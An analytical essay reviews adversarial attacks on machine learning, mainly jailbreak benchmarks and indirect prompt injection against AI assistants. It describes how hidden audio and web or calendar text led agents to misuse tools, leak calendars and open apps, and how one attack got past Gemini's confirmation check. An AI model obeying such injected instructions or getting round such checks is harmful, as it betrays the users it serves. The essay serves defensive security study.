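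Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often their judge was wrong. On replies that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false alarm rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the replies in the benchmark, even if none were unsafe. The reported rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks, so the judge must have been more accurate on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, but the published figures don't show by how much. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

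Disagreement about success had practical consequences in June 2026. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit. By that account, the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS wrote while the model was still unavailable, describes the severity as contested and recommends that the government set up a standing process to assess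 reports of jailbreaks.

### Searching and proving

Text is harder to search than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. Rando and colleagues observe that people still find stronger attacks on text than automated searches do, whereas automated searches find the stronger attacks on images.

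*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI combined publicly known techniques and counted universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Against the model Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 combinations guided by experts produced 385, about twelve times as many per attempt. But random search still found some, so the weakness of automated attacks no longer protects every model.

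Because effective prompts are hard to find, researchers also lose a useful check on their experiments. In image research, an attack without limits should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. If it fails, the experiment is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for chatbots, because even unconstrained attacks often fail without much manual effort. A failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker wasn't very good.

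Proofs run into a related problem. For a bounded attack, Schwinn and colleagues define the worst case around an input $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{out}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $C(x)$ contains the inputs the attacker may substitute for $x$, and $d_{out}$ measures how much the output changes. Any attack gives a lower bound on $\Delta(x)$, since the worst case is at least as bad as the one the attack found. A certificate is a proof of an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the defender knows roughly how robust the model is at $x$.

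For a chatbot, $C(x)$ includes every text, and no formula for $d_{out}$ measures harm. Attacks still give something like a lower bound, but a prover has no limited region to cover and no exact property to prove. Developers instead train models on known attacks, add separate detectors or make random changes to the prompt, and then test the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and defeated most of them.

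Results from even good tests are hard to compare because companies update their models without notice and surround them with filters. When an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model itself has improved or a filter now blocks that particular attack.

### Simpler goals

Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis. They propose that researchers stop measuring general harm in every study and work on smaller problems with clear answers, using open models that others can retest. One example tests whether a model uses slurs when told to, since a program can detect slurs far more reliably than harm. In another, researchers train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the attacker tries to get the key.

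Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. The opposing view, which Rando and colleagues discuss, is that researchers are right to skip artificial limits and study the attackers that chatbots actually face. Small changes to images were only a stand-in for real threats, and on this view, spending a decade on another stand-in would be a poor use of time.

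But a simple goal doesn't require limiting the prompt, and in both of Schwinn and colleagues' examples the attacker may still type anything. The secret key is the better test, because an attacker could succeed at eliciting a slur by asking the model to repeat it, but can't do this with a key they don't know. The key also restores the missing check on experiments. The researchers know that a working prompt exists, so a failed attack has missed it.

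But if the trigger were a random string and the model gave no hints about it, the attack would amount to guessing a password, and the test would reveal little about jailbreaks that exploit ordinary language. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could provide such models themselves, since academics know little about how commercial safeguards work.

Researchers could separately limit the prompt, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length to a given request. They could then compare two search methods fairly, on the same model with the same budget. The test could also expose a bad defence, because an unconstrained attacker can use any prefix that works. Passing it would be little evidence that a defence withstands other prompts. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger and mention that people have broken most leading models by simple rewording, a weakness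 that automated attacks had not revealed. A bounded test therefore seems useful for improving attacks and rejecting defences, but a developer shouldn't cite it as evidence that a chatbot is safe.

### A fixed set of known attacks

The MLCommons benchmark limits the attacker differently, allowing only one message per attack and no chance to adapt it after seeing the reply. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then sent versions of the requests altered by known jailbreak techniques. The rates of unsafe replies to the original and altered requests differed by 7.57 percentage points on average, a difference they call the resilience gap.

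Plain requests about violent crime got an unsafe reply only 1.56% of the time, but altered ones got one 16.67% of the time. Across all eleven categories, the rates under attack ranged from about 15% to 23%, while the rates for plain requests varied much more. This suggests that how reliably a model refuses plain requests is a poor predictor of how it will handle disguised ones.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the altered prompts, detected them as jailbreaks, or given disguised answers that the judge failed to interpret. An unconstrained attacker can't do worse than someone who asks directly, because the attacker could also send the plain request. These results are therefore an example of the hardness inversion that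 Gilmer and colleagues described for images. The fixed attacks were too weak to measure how robust those three models are.

The average also understates what a persistent user can do. The most effective category of attack got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and the least effective 12.0%, and a user can choose the most effective. A user can also try several attacks on the same request. If eleven attacks each had an 18.65% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply would be $1 - 0.8135^{11}$, or about 90%. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist others like it, but the chance is still likely to be well above 18.65%.

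### Price, time and accounts

Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and aims to make them expensive to find. FAR.AI also measures robustness by the cost of finding a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models of July 2026. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and, according to the accompanying press release, about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above roughly $14,200.

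FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum and doesn't certify the two stronger models as secure. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A skilled attacker would also need fewer attempts. A user refused by one chatbot can try another, so the relevant price is that of the cheapest model that can do the task.

The UK government reported in December 2025 that its AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took hours instead of minutes. CNAS reports that the institute needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In Anthropic's own test of newer safeguards, published in January 2026, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. These safeguards required about 1% more computation,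 compared with 23.7% for the previous version.

Anthropic set Fable 5's detectors to block many probably innocent requests, so that a prompt that narrowly evades them still wouldn't reach anything dangerous. After the Amazon report, the company trained a new detector that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. As with Google's block on the Burger King advertisement, blocking a known attack doesn't show whether the defense will block the next one.

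A company that runs its own chatbot can also watch for attackers trying prompt after prompt, since they may need hundreds to find one that works. OpenAI says that people review flagged activity and, when they find a serious violation, may close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 appeals, about one in ten. The ban total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how many jailbreakers the company caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it doesn't include attackers who escaped notice.

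A chatbot can't lock users out after five refusals, the way the phone locks after five failures, because it sometimes refuses harmless requests too. Anthropic's January safeguards refused 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. Somebody who sends 100 harmless prompts a day would get a refusal about every 20 days and reach five in just over three months. The company has to look for patterns instead, and an attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over several accounts or making them look like ordinary work. The attacker can still submit any single prompt, but has to keep a long series of them from looking suspicious.

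These limits don't apply to a model the attacker has downloaded. The attacker has no account to lose, nobody reviews the prompts, and the developer can't patch a copy on somebody else's computer. The attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, so they don't need a clever prompt.

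## Assistants that process other people's recordings and messages

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker and writes the whole prompt. But many assistants also process material from other people, for example when they summarise web pages, transcribe meetings or read out text messages. An attacker can put instructions into such material and wait for a user with a legitimate task to ask the assistant about it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and the user is its victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as outside content influencing a system's behaviour even though the content's source has no authority to direct that system.

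The attacker controls only part of the input. Write $u$ for the user's request, $z$ for the outside material and $f(u, z)$ for what the assistant does with them. The attacker chooses $z$ from the set $Z$ of possible recordings or messages, but cannot choose $u$ and usually doesn't know it. If $t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, the task is to

$$\text{find } z \in Z \text{ such that } \Pr_{u}[f(u, z) = t] \text{ is high}$$

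The attacker needs material that works with most of the requests a user might make, so finding one working input is no longer enough. The attacker's success again depends on an average over ordinary data.

Whether $t$ is wrong also depends on $u$. Emailing a calendar to a colleague is right if the user asked for it and wrong if the only request came from the recording. A rule against giving bomb instructions can be applied without considering the prompt, but an assistant's rule has to depend on what the user wants and not on instructions in the outside material. This is hard for a language model because it receives the user's request and the outside material as a single input and has no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

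The set $Z$ may be unrestricted or quite narrow, depending on whether a person will see or hear the material.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack on the newer models that process sound directly. A user might ask such a model to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's request.

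Write $a$ for an ordinary clip, called the carrier, $\hat{a}$ for the altered version, $M$ for the model and $B$ for the behaviour the attacker wants. In slightly simplified notation, the attack has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{Behaviour}(M(\hat{a}, u)) = B \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Similarity}(\hat{a}, a) > s$$

The first must hold whatever the user asks. The second requires the altered clip's similarity to the carrier to be at least $s$, so that the user doesn't notice the change.

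The method uses gradients to adjust a 15-second clip until the model starts its reply with text the attacker has chosen, such as an announcement that it will download a certain file. The model then tends to act on that text as if the user had requested it. To a listener, the changes should sound like room echo. Chen and colleagues fitted each clip to 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. On one model, clips fitted to a single context succeeded with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the target, while clips fitted to many succeeded with more than 77%.

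The tests covered 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The six kinds of misbehaviour were denying that the recording contained anything, refusing the request, stating falsehoods, passing on a phishing link, taking on a different persona and misusing tools. Average success on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%.

The lowest average comes from a two-step task in which the model had to list the user's calendar entries and email them to the attacker. Of the three models that could use tools, two completed the task in 95% and 83% of trials, but Voxtral-Mini did so in only 59% because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Attacks that didn't involve tools mostly failed against another model, SpeechGPT, with success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 sound tokens, which leaves an attacker few ways to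 adjust the input.

The attack also worked when it altered only a small part of a longer recording. When 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording were altered, the smallest model denied hearing anything in 58% of trials. With 30 seconds altered, the figure rose to 89%.

### Commercial agents and Microsoft's reply

AudioHijack computes gradients, so it needs the target model's weights. But companies sometimes publish the weights of a model they also sell as a service, or of a closely related model. Chen and colleagues took clips that had worked on their own copies of such models and sent them to three commercial voice agents. They used 50 successful clips for each misbehaviour, so the results measure how well working attacks transfer.

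| Commercial agent | Model used to make the clips | Range across six misbehaviours | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Open version of the same model | 53–98% | 58% |
| Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Open version of the same model | 52–97% | 65% |
| Mistral's Voxtral Small | Voxtral Mini | 14–65% | 41% |

Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model. Its lowest figure is for phishing links, which the model has to reproduce exactly.

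Microsoft replied to the magazine IEEE Spectrum in a statement that Futurism reprints, while Mistral did not respond. Microsoft thanked the researchers but pointed out that they had tested the model directly. It said that in practice, developers often build models into applications, where they can add more protection with Microsoft's tools and guidance.

This is a fair description of the experiment. Chen and colleagues sent requests straight to the models, defined the available tools themselves, and acknowledged that they did not examine complete platforms or devices. But the reply doesn't dispute that the model follows the hidden instructions, and it leaves each developer to ensure this does no harm. Futurism's own scenario, in which a video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker, goes beyond the evidence because the clips reached the agents as digital files, without passing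 through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

An attacker in the same room may not need the model's weights. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played instructions over a user's speech while the user was talking to an assistant. This attacker can only add sound to what the user says, and so doesn't control the whole recording. The ten methods included ultrasound, which had already worked on older smart speakers, noise-like speech, and commands in a foreign language. The average success rate against Gemini 3 Pro, one of 11 agents tested, was 69.10%. The researchers measured success by which tools the agent tried to use in a closed test environment, and they caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

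### When a recording has to sound normal

Chen and colleagues require the attack audio to sound similar to its carrier because the user is present during the attack. But a listener can notice a departure from the carrier only if they know what the carrier sounded like. Someone who attended a meeting might notice a strange echo in the recording, but a person opening a stranger's podcast has nothing to compare it with. The attacker then only needs a non-suspicious input, which here means a clip that passes for a normal podcast, and can choose the carrier or make a new one.

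Their own measurements are closer to this weaker requirement. They compared the altered clips with a copy of the carrier that had natural echo added, not with the original. By that standard the changes were slight, and the sound had over 700 times as much power as the difference. Software that estimates perceived speech quality gave the clips 3.16, compared with 2.23 for a more conventional attack. They did not run a listening test with people, so "imperceptible" in the title is a prediction from acoustic measurements.

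An earlier attack set no limit on how much the input could change. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues altered pictures and sounds to carry instructions that two open chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, then followed. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and one sound made PandaGPT produce a phishing message. The researchers had full access to both models and presented only a handful of examples as a proof of concept. They did not try to hide the changes, some of which looked like image-processing faults.

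Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept the content recognisable, which makes this a content-preserving perturbation. The attack was meant to steer a conversation about the picture, so the chatbot still had to be able to describe it. AudioHijack sets stricter limits on how the clip sounds, but both attacks share a weakness, because they work by making the model include the instruction in its reply, where the user can read it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals their attack.

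The same could happen with AudioHijack if the assistant displayed a sentence about emailing the calendar to an unknown address. An application that carries out tool calls without showing them would hide this evidence. Chen and colleagues found that injected tool calls generally worked better in the format software uses than when phrased as sentences, so an attacker has two reasons to prefer that format.

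The need to sound normal disappears when nobody plays the recording. Chen and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and that can fetch media from web pages and messages by itself. Users also hand over recordings they haven't heard, since avoiding an hour of listening is often why they want a summary. One assistant can therefore face several action spaces:

| How the recording arrives | Who hears it | What the attacker may submit |
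|---|---|---|
| The user plays a recording of a meeting they attended | Somebody who may remember the original | A version close to the original |
| The user plays a stranger's clip | Somebody with nothing to compare it with | Anything that sounds normal |
| The user uploads a file without playing it | Nobody, unless the user checks later | Any sound |
| An agent fetches a file by itself | Nobody | Any sound |

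In the last two rows, the attacker could simply record somebody reading out the instruction, but this won't work on every model. PandaGPT did not follow spoken instructions that Bagdasaryan and colleagues added to a recording, and some newer models also treat speech as material to analyse instead of as a command. Against such models, an attacker may still need an optimised sound, but it can be as loud and strange as they like.

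The success rates for AudioHijack therefore understate the risk for files that nobody plays, because Chen and colleagues searched only for clips that stay close to a carrier. Dropping that condition can only add clips that work.

Researchers sometimes keep the similarity condition in settings that hardly require it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models in three roles: a bank's telephone agent, a program that screens job interviews and a classifier for uploaded music. The altered sound had to survive compression, which phone networks and streaming services use to save bandwidth. On one model, 82% of the banking attacks and 84% of the English interview attacks worked before compression. At the lowest bitrate tested, these rates fell to 36% and 48%.

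In all three roles the attack makes a limited change to a natural-sounding clip, but for different reasons. A caller who talks only to the bank's software could play any noise that survives the phone line, unless an employee listens to the recording later. A job applicant has to allow for a recruiter who may play the interview. Somebody who uploads a copyrighted song has to keep it recognisable because listeners want to hear that song, just as viewers of the re-filmed boxing match wanted to see the fight. The limit on the change matters most for the music and may be unnecessary for the bank.

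### Text that only the assistant reads

Hiding instructions from people is much easier in text than in sound. A listener and an audio model receive the same sound wave, so an attacker has to exploit differences in how they interpret it. With a web page, the person sees the rendered page, while the assistant may read the underlying code. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), attackers shrink text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in comments and metadata that browsers don't display. An attacker can write anything in this hidden text without changing the visible page.

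The article summarises two investigations of the public web, by Google and by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched a collection that gains 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Many of the instructions it found were harmless, such as a request that AI agents write like a bird. Others were designed to steal access keys or delete the user's files. Forcepoint found one that specified a complete PayPal transaction for agents able to make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but malicious cases in Google's data rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

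Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The text meant for the recipient has to be convincing, but the hidden text meant for the assistant doesn't have to convince a person.

A calendar invitation can work the same way. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack on Google's assistant Gemini that the company Miggo Security found. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about their meetings, Gemini gave a harmless answer but also created a new event summarizing the user's private meetings. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. Google has since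 fixed the flaw.

### Gemini and phone notifications

In June 2026 the security company SafeBreach published an attack on Gemini's voice assistant. Gemini can read out a phone's notifications, so anyone able to trigger one, through WhatsApp, Slack or a text message, could put instructions into the conversation. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) points out that people mostly use this feature when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving, so they hear what Gemini reads out but don't look at the message itself.

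The researchers could control what Gemini told the user just by sending a message. For instance, they could make it announce an invented request from the user's manager. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications.

Making Gemini act was harder because, after SafeBreach's earlier attack through calendar invitations, Google had stopped instructions in outside content from starting unrelated tools. Google had also blocked a workaround in which the instructions took effect only after the user said something like "thanks". When SafeBreach tried that workaround again, it failed every time.

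But Gemini did open a window if it first asked the user for permission and the user said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the assistant's last output with the user's reply. The researchers then got Gemini to produce two questions. One asked for permission to open the window, in a form that the user couldn't understand or didn't hear. The other was harmless and audible. The user said yes to the harmless question, and the check counted that as permission to open the window.

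In this way SafeBreach opened windows, changed the information Gemini stored about the user and scheduled a daily task that read out recent messages. A separate weakness let the researchers start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Gemini opened only links to sites that Google considered safe, but it followed redirects from those sites to other apps.

The attacker could send any text, and the user did not have to see it. But what Gemini said aloud had to avoid raising suspicion, and the attacker could influence that speech but didn't write it directly. SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a program that looks for malicious instructions, had stopped the attacks.

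### Limiting what outside content can trigger

Content classifiers and models that have learned to ignore injected instructions both have to recognise malicious inputs. Models have become much better at this. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

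Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted attacks far better. The Decoder reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous version. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

These results mean that attacks take more effort, but the tests cover only a sample of $Z$, and an attacker may use any input outside that sample. One malicious page can also reach many assistants. If it reached 10,000 and 2% of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would control 200 assistants. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

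Chen and colleagues also tried several ways to recognise their altered audio. Warning the model in its prompt usually lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points, and asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks. The best detector measured how strongly the reply depended on the recording compared with the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% once the attacker adjusted the clips to evade it. This adjustment lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

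Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't require anybody to recognise the attack. Write $A(u)$ for the actions that the user's request justifies. A safe assistant satisfies

$$f(u, z) \in A(u) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Testing cannot establish this for a model alone because $Z$ is far too large. But a separate program can block every action outside $A(u)$. If that program determines $A(u)$ from the user's request alone, the outside material has no influence on which actions it allows. The rule then holds for every recording and message, including those that sound abnormal and kinds nobody has invented yet.

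The simplest version is to give the assistant fewer powers. Forcepoint considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages a low risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. Combinations of powers also matter. ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*, a Japanese article on these attacks, describes an agent that may both read a company's internal documents and visit outside websites. A malicious website can then use the agent to leak the documents. Removing either power would prevent this.

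A fixed list of permissions can still be too broad. A calendar assistant needs permission to create events, so such a list would not have stopped the attack that Miggo found. Limiting the assistant to the actions each request needs would have stopped it, because answering a question about Tuesday's meetings requires reading the calendar but not writing to it. $A(u)$ is harder to work out for vaguer requests. If a user tells an agent to deal with their email, almost any reply, deletion or forwarded attachment might be part of the job.

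Developers often handle such cases by asking the user. According to ITmedia, ChatGPT warns users before it opens an unverified link, and the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before its agent fetches an unknown address. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation also blocked some of the AudioHijack attacks, although the model only tended to make them and no rule enforced this.

In the Gemini case, the confirmation failed because Google's check relied on the conversation, which the attacker had influenced. It would be safer for the phone's own software to write the question based on the action about to happen, and to ask it separately from anything the model says. A driver would then hear "Open the bedroom window?" and could say no. The question also has to describe the final action, since a user who approves opening a web address may not know that it redirects to a video call.

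Limiting an assistant's permissions does not stop an attacker from influencing what it tells the user, because answering is part of every request. An assistant with no tools can still read out a fake message from the user's manager or leave a warning out of a summary. This might mislead the user into sending documents to the attacker.

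## Spam, malware and road signs

An attacker who hides text from everyone except an AI assistant can write any text that works on the assistant. Spammers have less freedom, even though they write their messages from scratch, because a person has to read the advertisement and want to buy something. An attacker without that constraint could get past a spam filter by sending an empty email or a soup recipe. Neither would sell anything, and the filter would be right to deliver both.

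A malware detector should likewise pass a program that only prints the date. An attacker of either system has to search $S$, the smaller set of inputs that do the attacker's job, for one that the model labels harmless. The attack is difficult only because the input must come from $S$. Even a perfect filter would fail a test that left out this requirement.

### Messages and programs with a job to do

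A spam message has to work on human readers, but they can understand text that has been heavily altered. Some spammers therefore misspell the words that filters associate with spam. People still understand "ch3ap p1lls", although neither word is on a filter's list. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early study that built a filter to withstand this tactic. Other tricks could still beat the filter, but it addressed something spammers were actually doing. They also repeat a point from older work on spam, that a spammer who has to get one particular message through has fewer options than one who is satisfied if any advertisement arrives.

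Malware has to run and do its damage. This rules out nearly all possible files, since most strings of bytes don't run, but a vast number remain. A malware author can encrypt the harmful part, attach a short routine that decrypts it, and vary the result so that no two copies look alike. Ready-made tools called packers also disguise a program's contents. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris consider packing an easier way past modern antivirus systems than any attack that uses machine learning.

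Some malware defences nevertheless use the bounded model from image research. They represent each program as a list of features and assume that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen malicious program and changes only a few features. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible because malware authors write their own programs and think about the detector's features only when it helps them.

Attackers can also add material that has nothing to do with the payload. The antivirus product Cylance combined a machine learning detector with a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the whitelist and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that this rediscovered an old attack on spam filters, in which spammers padded their messages with "good words" typical of legitimate mail. They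 argue that most companies don't need more robust models, but they make an exception for antivirus companies, because anybody can buy an antivirus product and take it apart at home.

The payload also helps the defender. A spammer can respell a word in seconds, but the advertisement must still give customers a way to reply. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that even a faulty classifier can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

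### A stream that has to stay watchable

Someone who pirates a boxing match has a stricter requirement than a spammer, because the audience wants to see that specific match. Here $S$ depends on the original recording, so the attack is a content-preserving perturbation.

Viewers want the pirate to succeed and may even help, which is an advantage most attackers lack. Gilmer and colleagues cite a report of pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos, where viewers presumably have to turn the picture until they find the film.

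In a related case, someone uploads an intimate picture of another person to harass them. The site's users neither help the attacker nor try to stop the attack, but they must be able to recognise the victim for the harassment to work. The attacker can therefore crop, recolour or frame the picture, but can't blur the face.

The strongest MNIST defence of the time was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues tested it without that limit, changing only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got every one wrong.

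A larger limit wouldn't have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals that a ball big enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, which a classifier should label differently.

### Attacks that obey the rules of a network

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested whether requirements of this kind protect a model by leaving the attacker little to change. They studied network intrusion detection, which sorts traffic into harmless connections and various attacks. The detector receives a record of each connection, with features such as the protocol and the port number.

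An attacker can't fill in such a record freely. Some features allow only certain values, such as 0 or 1. Others depend on each other, so a record with TCP packet flags must also list TCP, a standard internet protocol, as its protocol. The attacker may have no control over some features, such as the time a signal takes to travel to the other computer and back. The researchers wrote the dependencies as logical rules, for example

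$$\forall x: \; x_{TCP} \Rightarrow x_{port} \in [1, \dots, 65535]$$

One rule requires every TCP record to have a port number in the valid range. A program learned the rules from the training data, and it permitted any combination of features that occurred in at least one record.

The first attack finds the feature that would most help produce the label the attacker wants, checks that the rules allow a change, raises or lowers the value, and repeats. The second computes a single pattern of changes in advance and applies it to many records. The researchers achieved misclassification rates above 95%, about the same as on images. Records made to fool one model also fooled others, in up to 93% of cases for the first attack and up to 100% for the second. Even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attempts succeeded.

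Sheatsley and colleagues call images an "unconstrained domain" because an attacker can set every pixel. This differs from an unconstrained input, because their attacks on both images and network data start from an existing example and try to change as few values as possible.

The result is good evidence that rules alone don't make a model safe, but the attacks had advantages an intruder would lack. They altered numbers in a dataset and used the model's gradients. An intruder has to generate real traffic that produces the altered numbers, and usually can't inspect the detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such attacks are impractical, especially against models that keep changing.

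*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees, noting that operators don't design these detectors for outsiders to query. It considers simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack. It also counts the rules linking the features as an obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% that Sheatsley and colleagues achieved under such rules. The intruder's lack of access to the model seems a better explanation.

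### The stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often use a road sign as their example of a real threat. An attacker slightly changes a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and drives into the junction.

Gilmer and colleagues ask why the attacker would keep the change slight. Someone who wants cars to crash at that junction could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works against any classifier, in any light and from any angle, because there is no longer a standing stop sign to detect.

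As with the spoken command that opens a door, the machine learning model has made no error. The car is unsafe because it relies on the sign being there, and a perfectly robust classifier wouldn't change that. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions are missing signs they should have. Pedestrians may wear T-shirts with road signs on them, and Gilmer and colleagues found many sellers offering such shirts. Designers have to build cars that handle these situations safely, whether or not anyone attacks them.

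The two attacks aren't quite equivalent, though. A fallen sign endangers human drivers too, so somebody will probably report it within a day. A few odd stickers could mislead cars for weeks while human drivers ignore them. An attacker with a grudge against self-driving cars in particular might think the stickers worth the effort. But a car that copes with missing signs should also cope with many signs that its classifier overlooks, whereas a robust classifier doesn't help when a sign is gone.

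Robustness has a price as well, because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate when the price is worth paying. Write $A$ for the normal model's accuracy, $z$ for the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ for the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

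$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad \text{which gives} \quad z = Ap$$

If the normal model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and attacks make up 1% of all inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. Attacks on road signs would surely be much rarer. If vandals altered one sign in 10,000 and the normal model read 99% of ordinary signs correctly, the robust model could be only about 0.01 percentage points less accurate than that. If each error on an altered sign counted ten times as much as an ordinary one, it could be about 0.1 percentage points less accurate. Knocked-over signs don't count towards $p$, because the robust model can't read them either.

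Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could try to avoid speeding fines with a subtly altered number plate that cameras misread. But if the fine goes to somebody else, that person can challenge it, and a human will then look at the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues expect the driver to prefer a retractable cover or fake mud, which also works against a human reviewer. Likewise, if a cash machine misreads the amount on an altered cheque, a bank clerk who compares the picture with the transaction can reverse the payment, whereas an ordinary forgery might go unnoticed for longer.

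### Guesswork and blurred logos

Attackers who can submit any input often succeed without any skill. Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for its mistakes and found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. As far as anyone knows, these users had no machine learning expertise and no information about the model.

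In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until one causes an error. If a model gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong, someone who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. The tweets don't show how often people failed to fool the app, however, since few would post a picture it classified correctly.

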